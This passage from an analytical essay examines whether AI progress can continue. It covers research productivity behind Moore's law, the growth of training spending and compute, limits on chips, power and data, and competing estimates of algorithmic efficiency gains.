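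The most important missing data are on research. Federal research spending grew very quickly during the war, but Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product. Their regressions therefore cannot measure how much of either effect came from research. This limitation matters most for technologies that depend on research, such as computer chips and AI.

### The researchers behind Moore's law

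The best-known attempt to measure research effort directly is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as it did in the early 1970s. Moore's law is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but by this measure the industry had to keep expanding its research to maintain that pace.

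Nobody has a list of everyone who worked on chips. Bloom and colleagues instead gathered the research and development spending of dozens of semiconductor firms and divided it by the wages of skilled workers, which gave an "effective" number of researchers. They then used a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

According to Asterisk's essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density grew at a constant 35% a year, doubling every two years. Research productivity must therefore have fallen to an eighteenth of its former level, or by about 7% a year. Similarly, yields of the main American crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on them expanded between sixfold and 24-fold.

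Sahal's formula applies here too, with research in place of production. Over those 43 years density doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled 4.2 times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. If density depends only on cumulative research, and research had been growing at the same pace before 1971, then holding annual research at its 1971 level would have given about 10 doublings of density by 2014 instead of 21.5. Chips would have become about a thousand times denser rather than three million times, and the line on the logarithmic graph would have steadily flattened.

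This calculation and the identity that Bloom and colleagues use both assume that research caused the progress. If density had grown with time alone, they would still have measured an 18-fold fall in research productivity. Transistors would almost certainly not have shrunk without research, but we can't tell from the figures how much each additional researcher contributed, because effort and density both grew steadily over the same period.

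The main criticism, made by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, is that Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose rather than fell. Chips gained transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so each researcher was about 64,000 times more productive. The critics also call Bloom and colleagues inconsistent for measuring medical ideas by years of life saved rather than by percentage growth in life expectancy.

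In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit and say they are asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to sustain. Guzey and colleagues accept that the unit makes no difference to that narrower question. A forecaster who wants to know whether Moore's law would continue if research budgets were frozen needs only the growth rate and the amount of research. The chip data can't support a claim as broad as the word "ideas" in the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper implies, but the objection doesn't affect the finding that matters for extrapolation.

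The critics' doubts about the size of the increase are more relevant to a forecast. The 18-fold figure includes chip companies' research on software and other products. Bloom and colleagues estimate an eightfold rise when they count only semiconductor research. Guzey and colleagues show that further assumptions could eliminate even this rise. If half of today's semiconductor research serves products other than processors, the rise is fourfold. If the most gifted engineers have moved to software companies, the remaining researchers may have no more talent in total than the smaller workforce of 1971.

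Bloom and colleagues respond that less able researchers earn less, so research spending already adjusts for talent. The critics doubt this because pay varies much less than ability. For example, Steve Wozniak earned only about a fifth more than the average male graduate while designing the first Apple computers. Still, the critics call their calculation hypothetical and consider it extremely unlikely that constant effort sustained Moore's law. Even an eightfold rise means research effort had to double about every 14 years, compared with about every ten for an 18-fold rise.

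A newer objection is that growth has become harder to find, but ideas have not. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched US patents with census records of all American firms from 1977 onward. They found that patents per dollar of research have risen, as have "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. A given percentage increase in a firm's research spending also went with a larger percentage increase in patents in the 2010s than in the late 1970s. They suspect that other factors, such as regulation or market structure, have held back economic growth.

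Firms patent only some of their ideas, and the researchers acknowledge that unpatented ideas could have become harder to find. Their objection is strongest against economy-wide figures, because an invention must reach the market before it raises productivity. Chip density measures technical success more directly, so the case for rising research effort behind Moore's law is stronger than the case for the economy as a whole.

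### Looking for a break in the AI trend

In AI, almost every kind of effort has grown at once, and much faster than in the chip industry. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI that the total staff of frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, a workforce grows 18-fold in about two and a half to four years, whereas the effective number of chip researchers took 43 years to grow that much. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If this effort drives the results, the AI trend depends on growth in staff and computing that can't last nearly as long as the growth behind Moore's law did.

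These inputs are difficult to combine into one measure of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes averaging the growth rates of research staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that help with research, weighted by developers' spending on each. Developers don't publish the figures this requires. Outsiders know roughly how much computing power developers have, but not how much goes into experiments or what the experiments are for.

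The record so far also contains little that could separate the inputs from one another or from time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) considers the length of software tasks that AI models complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing power also grew exponentially. The paper assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need computing power. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the growth rate of task length, so the doubling time would stretch to 14 months. Data from a period when both grew steadily can't confirm this, for the reason Sahal gave. If researchers' thinking or outside progress contributes independently of computing power, the slowdown would be milder.

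*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ran into the same difficulty in separating staff from computing power. It used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far one can replace the other, and the answer depended heavily on the statistical model. In a version that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two were strong complements, so more or better researchers would achieve little without more computing power. The paper also notes that its measures of research computing and wages are limited.

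Testing which input drives progress requires a period in which one input leaves its trend while the others continue. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has slowed since 2023, which may indicate such a period, but the training compute of frontier models has so far kept growing at the same rate. The reason for a slowdown would also matter. If investors cut spending because models had stopped improving, poor results would have caused the fall in effort, so the episode would show little about how effort affects results. A slowdown caused by a shortage of chips or electricity would be more like the change in wartime orders, which happened for reasons unrelated to cost.

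The most informative case might be a developer that lost access to new chips but kept its researchers. If its progress slowed in proportion to the lost computing power, computing power would be the likely cause of the trend. If it kept up, its researchers might be the reason, but it might also have copied methods from competitors who still had chips. An observer would have to check where the improvements came from, because copied progress would end if the whole industry ran short of chips.

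## Separating spending from cheaper hardware, and the supply of data

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) estimated that almost all growth in the overall stock of computing capacity in the United States came from the falling price of an operation per second, while investment rose much more slowly. Frontier training compute, by contrast, has grown mainly because developers spend more each year. If it had grown in the same way as the overall stock, its growth would be a form of Moore's law and could continue for as long as chips kept getting cheaper.

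### How much of the growth is money

Training compute equals the money that a developer spends on it multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys, so its yearly growth factor is the product of two others. The yearly factors from Epoch AI, 3.5 for training cost and 1.49 for chip performance per dollar, give

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Epoch AI's direct estimate is fivefold. To divide growth between two factors that multiply, one compares their logarithms:

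ln 3.5 / (ln 3.5 + ln 1.49) = 1.25 / 1.65 = 0.76

Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, and cheaper chips account for about one quarter. If spending stayed constant, training compute would double every 1.7 years, close to the pace of Moore's law, instead of every 5.2 months.

The close match is partly luck, because the rates cover different periods. The compute trend starts in 2020, the chip trend covers only 2023 to 2025, and the dashboard gives no starting year for costs. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% for the 49% figure. That figure is based on peak speeds from specification sheets and the price of the chip alone. These chips account for only about half the cost of a training run, and the rest goes to other hardware and energy.

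Longer records show slower progress in chips. Epoch AI has also estimated that performance per dollar grew 35% a year (interval 25% to 47%). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers Nvidia's data-center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed doubled every 1.43 years for calculations with 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years with 32-bit numbers, while release prices doubled about every five years. After accounting for the price rises, performance per dollar grew by about 41% a year for 16-bit calculations and 32% for 32-bit.

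Estimates of spending differ too. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with an interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Multiplying 2.4 by 1.35 gives only 3.2, well short of the growth in compute, so combining mismatched series can leave much of the growth unexplained.

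Comparing two models avoids the mismatch because it requires no assumption about periods. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in May 2020, with 3.1×10^23 operations at a cost of $2 million in 2023 dollars. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5×10^26 operations and $500 million. Compute rose about 1,600-fold, while cost rose 250-fold and compute per dollar rose 6.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 75% of the growth in compute, or between 70% and 80% allowing for rounding in the costs. Two models are a small sample, however.

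The split between spending and cheaper hardware can change quickly. Epoch AI's quarterly data on chip purchases add up to $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For the chip market as a whole, spending therefore accounted for about 85% of the growth in computing power bought in 2024 and 43% in 2025.

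Another way to divide the growth is by what developers do with the money. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a frontier training run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these account for about 41%, 33% and 27% of the growth. More chips and longer runs raise the cost of training, and so do faster chips if they are more expensive. Nvidia's GB300, for example, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold.

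### Where 3.5-fold growth leads

The price of computing can fall for decades without using up anyone's income. But spending has to come from revenue or from investors who expect revenue later, and both are small parts of an economy that grows by a few percent a year. The table projects the cost of the largest training run, starting from Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million. One column uses the current growth rate and the other uses the older rate from Cottier and colleagues.

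| Middle of the year | Cost at 3.5-fold a year | Cost at 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (Grok 4) | $0.49 billion | $0.49 billion |
| 2026 | $1.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 2028 | $21 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2030 | $257 billion | $39 billion |
| 2032 | $3.2 trillion | $225 billion |
| 2034 | $39 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 2035 | $135 trillion | $3.1 trillion |

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. If the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold a year, a single run would cost that much by the spring of 2035. Doubling the world economy would delay this by less than seven months. At 2.4-fold annual growth, the cost would reach that level in 2039.

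The starting point is a year and a half old because developers have become more secretive. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the fivefold trend had continued, someone should have trained a model with five times as much compute by then. Some company may well have done so, but the latest part of the trend is less certain than the earlier part.

Developers also spend more than the cost of one training run, since they need computing power for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If fourfold growth continued, Anthropic alone would be spending more than $1 trillion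 a year by early 2029.

### Revenue and borrowing

Revenue has so far kept up. You and Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. If revenue stayed at the August level, one training run on the 3.5-fold trend would cost a full year's revenue by late 2029. If revenue instead tripled every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it shows that soon either revenue growth will slow or AI will transform the economy.

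Lenders let developers spend before the revenue arrives. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind that program and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Much of this debt depends on guarantees from Anthropic's suppliers. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google-designed AI chips, and Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. The investors charge 8.5% interest on the unprotected $4.5 billion and 5.75% on the largest protected part.

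The large technology companies that own most of the data centers have less room to increase spending than they did. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To increase spending beyond that point, the companies would have to borrow, raise money from new shareholders or make cuts elsewhere. Lenders can advance money against several years of expected revenue, but they are unlikely to keep doing so if the revenue doesn't come.

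### Chips, power and time

A frontier developer's computing power can also grow faster than the industry's if the developer takes a larger share of the chips. Since the slowdown after 2023, chip sales measured in computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If training runs grow fivefold a year while the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the stock doubles every year. That share was about 2.5% in 2025, so it would reach 100% in a little over five years.

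Developers would run short of chips sooner because they use them for much more than their largest training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

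Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. To keep compute growing fourfold a year with chips that improve by 49% a year, the industry would have to multiply this spending by 2.7 each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would spend about $50 trillion in 2031. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. Even without that acceleration, it doesn't expect progress to stop, since constant spending still adds chips every year and researchers can improve their methods.

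In 2025, chip production was limited by shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. The size and bandwidth of memory on Nvidia's chips have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half as fast as the chips' 16-bit computing speed. Growth in operations per dollar therefore overstates progress for tasks that depend on moving data in and out of memory.

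A data center that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build and costs $38 billion up front. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta plans one with the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. Because construction takes so long, developers have already ordered much of what they will use in the next two years, which makes those years easier to forecast than later ones.

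Longer training runs will probably stop adding to compute growth before any of the larger limits applies. Since 2020 the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little sense, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. On the current trend, developers would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

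The most detailed case for continued growth is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025. It examines investment, data, hardware and energy, and finds no single compelling reason for the trends to end before 2030. If they continue, the largest models of 2030 will take about 10^29 operations to train, 200 times as many as Grok 4. Power for frontier training runs has grown 2.1-fold a year, and the largest run would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than almost any power plant produces. To meet that demand, developers could split a run among several sites or add off-grid power from gas turbines and solar panels with batteries.

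*AI in 2030* also cites theoretical work that leaves room for at least a 50-fold improvement in AI hardware, although progress could slow earlier, as it did for ordinary processors when Dennard scaling ended. It identifies investment as the largest uncertainty. That conclusion is reasonable for the years to 2030, but it assumes that costs grow about 2.5-fold a year. At the newer rate of 3.5-fold, costs after five years would be more than five times as high as at the 2.5-fold rate.

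### The 3.4-month doubling time

An earlier compute trend has already broken for this reason. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. This compute increased 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A two-year doubling time would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

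Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser (2022) made the same argument in *AI and Compute* by projecting the cost of training until it exceeded the economic output of the United States. They found that the trend would become unsustainable before 2030 even if compute per dollar doubled every two years.

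Growth in compute had already slowed by then. Lohn and Musser wrote that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model. That was only twice OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017. At the old pace, compute would have grown roughly 500-fold in the two and a half years between them. OpenAI's formula would also have predicted about a 300,000-fold increase over the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, but compute rose about 1,600-fold.

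Part of the error came from OpenAI's original trend line, which was based on a small selection of well-known systems. These included DeepMind's Go programs, which used far more compute than other models of their time. Using data on many more models, Epoch AI found that training compute grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022, and it later recommended a figure of four- to fivefold. Carey was right that developers couldn't afford to keep up the old rate, but compute kept growing exponentially at a lower rate, and AI kept improving. Likewise, the calculation that ends with a training run costing as much as the world economy gives only a date by which 3.5-fold growth must have slowed, not when it will slow or what rate will follow.

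### The supply of human text

Compute is useful only if there is data to train on. Our World in Data reports that the amount of data used in training has doubled every nine to ten months since 2010, and that datasets for language models have roughly tripled each year. *AI in 2030* puts the growth for language models at 2.7-fold a year. Since the compute needed to train on text is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of text, models can grow about 1.9-fold a year if compute grows fivefold and data grows 2.7-fold.

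*AI in 2030* estimates that there are between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens of publicly available text written by people. On current trends, a frontier training run could use all of it before 2030. The tenfold uncertainty in the stock changes the date it runs out by only about 2.3 years if datasets grow 2.7-fold a year. Images, audio and video might also increase the stock tenfold or more, which would delay that date by about as long again. It isn't clear that a model would learn as much from a token of video as from a token of text.

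More text doesn't guarantee a better model either. In pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict general material, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that reviewers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and mentions weaker algorithms as a possible reason. Better data raises algorithmic efficiency, so it can partly make up for having less data.

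### Data that models produce

Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. This works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a programming problem many times, automatic tests score the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to working programs. People need to supply only the problems and the tests. *AI in 2030* estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from tens of millions of tokens of human data. The model generated trillions of tokens in the process.

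Models can generate text in large quantities: in early 2024 OpenAI's were producing about 100 billion tokens a day for all purposes, or more than 36 trillion a year. But good synthetic data takes more compute than human text, because a model must make several attempts at each problem, software must simulate the task, and sometimes another model must judge the result. Overcoming a shortage of text therefore depends partly on having enough computing power, and the money to pay for it. The rapid fall in the price of a given level of performance helps, because it makes text of a given quality cheaper to generate.

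It is uncertain how much model-generated text can add to the supply of data. The text reflects what the model has already learned, which may not include some important abilities. *AI in 2030* mentions some early evidence of such a limit for reasoning models, but adds that tests and simulations can supply information the model didn't have. In fields without an easy test, developers have to rely on people or on a model's own judgment. They also need specialized data that models can't generate, such as the experimentally measured protein structures behind DeepMind's AlphaFold.

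### Ore, silicon and sites

Older technologies have also run into limits on materials and land. Mining companies usually dig the richest ore first, and wind developers choose the windiest sites. In the 2000s, a shortage of purified silicon stalled the fall in solar panel prices for several years, until new factories ended the shortage. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* found that the price of coal, which fluctuated without a long-term trend, limited how far the price of electricity could fall, however cheap power plants became.

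The best argument for treating data like ore is that developers have already collected the text that was easiest to find, and what remains is harder to obtain, less useful or privately owned. On this view, scarcity would raise prices and encourage substitutes, as it does with ore, so a shortage would slow the trend without ending it. Synthetic data would then add to the supply, as the new silicon factories did.

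The strongest objection to comparing data to a raw material is that training doesn't use data up. A power plant burns coal for every kilowatt-hour, but a developer needs training text only once for each model, however many answers the model later gives. The same text is easy to copy and can be reused for every later model. Scarce data therefore adds more to the fixed cost of a new model than to the cost of each answer. But data is harder than ore to replace in one respect, because a second ton of identical ore yields as much metal as the first, while a second copy of a book improves a model little.

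The comparison with ore fits the frontier better than the price of fixed performance. Developers can reach an existing score more cheaply by reusing old data and having a stronger model write more, but reaching a new score may require information that no model or dataset yet contains. If data became scarce, progress at the frontier would probably stay steady in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and be slower in fields where only people or experiments can check them.

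## Measuring algorithmic efficiency and comparing it with Moore's law

Developers use more compute as spending rises and chips get cheaper, and better algorithms also let them get more out of each operation. Researchers measure this algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much training compute two models need to reach the same score. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 a newer model could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with 1/44 of the compute. Algorithmic efficiency had risen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have given an 11-fold rise over the same period. Hernandez and Brown suggested that algorithmic progress might follow its own version of Moore's law.

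Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the measurement to text. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's error in predicting text from standard collections such as Wikipedia articles. To these they fitted a scaling law with a term for time:

error = E + A/(N·exp(nt))^α + B/(D·exp(dt))^β

N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), D is the number of tokens of training data, and t is the year. The formula assumes that better methods increase the value of each parameter and each token at steady rates, n and d respectively. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so better methods alone make effective compute grow at the rate n + d. If better methods doubled the value of a parameter every 24 months and the value of a token every 12 months, effective compute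 would double every 8 months.

The fit gave a doubling time for algorithmic efficiency of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At 8.4 months, the compute needed to reach a given error fell 2.7-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, this is almost three times as fast as Moore's law.

### Why methods are hard to separate from compute

Extrapolating this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. But Ho and colleagues never observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. They also point out that new methods and larger budgets arrived together, so it is hard to tell which reduced the error. Sahal's result implies the same difficulty for older technologies, where time and cumulative production rise together.

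Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on how much of a rise in scores is attributed to compute rather than better methods. Suppose the best score rises by ten points in a year in which compute grows tenfold. If a tenfold increase in compute adds eight points, better methods added the other two, which is equivalent to using 10^(2/8), or about 1.8, times as much compute. If the same increase adds only four points, better methods added six, which is equivalent to using 10^(6/4), or about 32, times as much. The rise in the best score is equally consistent with both estimates.

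Researchers estimate how much compute improves models by comparing large and small models from the same period. This works only if the models are equally well made. If the largest models also come from the developers with the best methods, researchers attribute some of the gains from those methods to compute, and so underestimate progress in methods. If developers train smaller models more carefully, researchers overestimate it. Parker Whitfill raised this problem and calculated that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the 2024 study's estimate, according to Anson Ho, the study's lead author, who calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

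### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

Later estimates use benchmark scores as well as prediction error. The highest is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. For each of a series of scores on an index of benchmarks, Scher found the models that set successive records for reaching that score with the least training compute, then drew a line through them from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold in an average that gives more weight to the scores Scher trusted most.

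The table lists this estimate with four others. One comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Another comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), which placed models on a single scale built from many tests. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), estimated a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

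| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Error in predicting text |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | Statistical model, mostly of pretraining |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | 3.5-fold | not given per year | Scores on one test, adjusted for compute and developer |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Combined scale of many benchmarks |
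| MIRI, 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | Least compute that reached each score |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. The first is a 95% interval that the researchers widened after updating their data, while the last is Scher's 80% interval around an overall judgment of 20-fold. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues also estimated 10-fold and 20-fold gains using two other methods. Public summaries tend to give a narrower range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, cites a 2024 study and puts the gain at two- to sixfold a year.

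Much of the gap between threefold and sixtyfold arises because the estimates measure different things. Catch-up efficiency is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Frontier efficiency is the gain that better methods and data give a developer who already has the strongest models. Scher's figure is for catching up, which is easier because the newcomer can learn from the leader.

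The most direct way to do so is distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. Ho describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT with only 3% of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training, algorithmic efficiency rose about 33-fold. But someone starting from nothing would have had to train BERT first, using 103% of BERT's training compute in total. Distillation also does not let a developer surpass the best existing model with the same compute. Multiplying the fivefold yearly growth in frontier compute by Scher's sixtyfold gain would therefore greatly exaggerate progress at the frontier.

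Scher's data also include reasoning models, whereas the threefold estimate from 2024 covers only pretraining. Ho puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some benchmarks. The gain is real, but part of it comes from using more compute for each answer, which a measure of training compute leaves out. Developers publish little about the compute they use after pretraining, so nobody can yet measure a long-run trend for that stage.

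Choosing the model that needed the least compute to reach each score also selects for extreme cases. Mertens and colleagues analyzed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and found large differences in efficiency even between models by the same developer. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times less compute for a given score than one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and date. At threefold a year, that gap equals more than three years of progress. The least compute that reached a score of 15% on their test, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold among the major developers and almost 8,000-fold with small ones included.

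With few models at each score, such lines can become absurdly steep. One of Scher's falls 30,000-fold a year. In Ho's example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold drop every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of frontier models. The sample may exaggerate this share, because compute at the top of their data rose nearly 5,000-fold, whereas growth of fivefold a year would have produced about a 56-fold increase over the same period. Their best model from the first year is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which was stronger.

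Ho's own best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, including gains after pretraining, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The disagreement matters for forecasts of what happens when AI does AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that the rate of efficiency progress contributed more uncertainty to such a forecast than all other inputs combined.

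### The same inventions at small and large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments, rather than comparing finished models, to find out which inventions could have produced a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. They started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error.

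No single component made a large difference. Better placement of the normalization step, which keeps signals in the network at a similar size, improved efficiency 1.87-fold. A newer optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, improved it 1.67-fold, and a newer way of encoding word order improved it 1.44-fold. The other gains were smaller.

The gains also overlapped. When the researchers reverted four components at once to approximate an early Transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, well below the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the separate effects. Any estimate that multiplies the gains from many separate papers is therefore likely to be too high.

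They next compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that many language models used before researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017. They trained both types at a range of sizes, subtracted an error floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to each:

Transformer: error above the floor = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

LSTM: error above the floor = 39.7·C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's error falls more steeply with compute than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with scale. To match the error of a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows as C^0.39, which makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large for every tenfold increase in C. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an error of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5 above it.

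A second gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake in how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The mistake wasted little compute at the scale of Kaplan's experiments but more as compute budgets grew.

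Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3×10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The last group includes a twofold gain, taken from other studies, for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The total falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5, which better data or untested inventions might explain. For a developer with a small budget of 10^16 operations, however, the same decade of inventions yields a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would give.

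Much of the apparent yearly progress may then come from rising compute rather than new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use mixture of experts. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The series introduces no new algorithms, so efficiency relative to the LSTM rises only because more compute increases the gain from a change that researchers made years earlier.

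Effective compute treats training compute and algorithmic efficiency as independent, which is a serious problem when efficiency depends on compute. There is then no single efficiency multiplier for a given year, because the multiplier varies with the size of the compute budget and the older method chosen for comparison.

The exact numbers are much less certain than the general pattern. The experiments used fewer than 10^18 operations, so the 2023 results rely on extrapolating the fitted lines to more than 10,000 times as much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, keeping the measured error at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. Researchers have also spent far less effort on tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers,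 so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

Other evidence suggests that the results understate the role of scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. The gain is sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought also calculates that efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of that slower growth comes from one change, the switch to Transformers.

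### How much of the gain is better data

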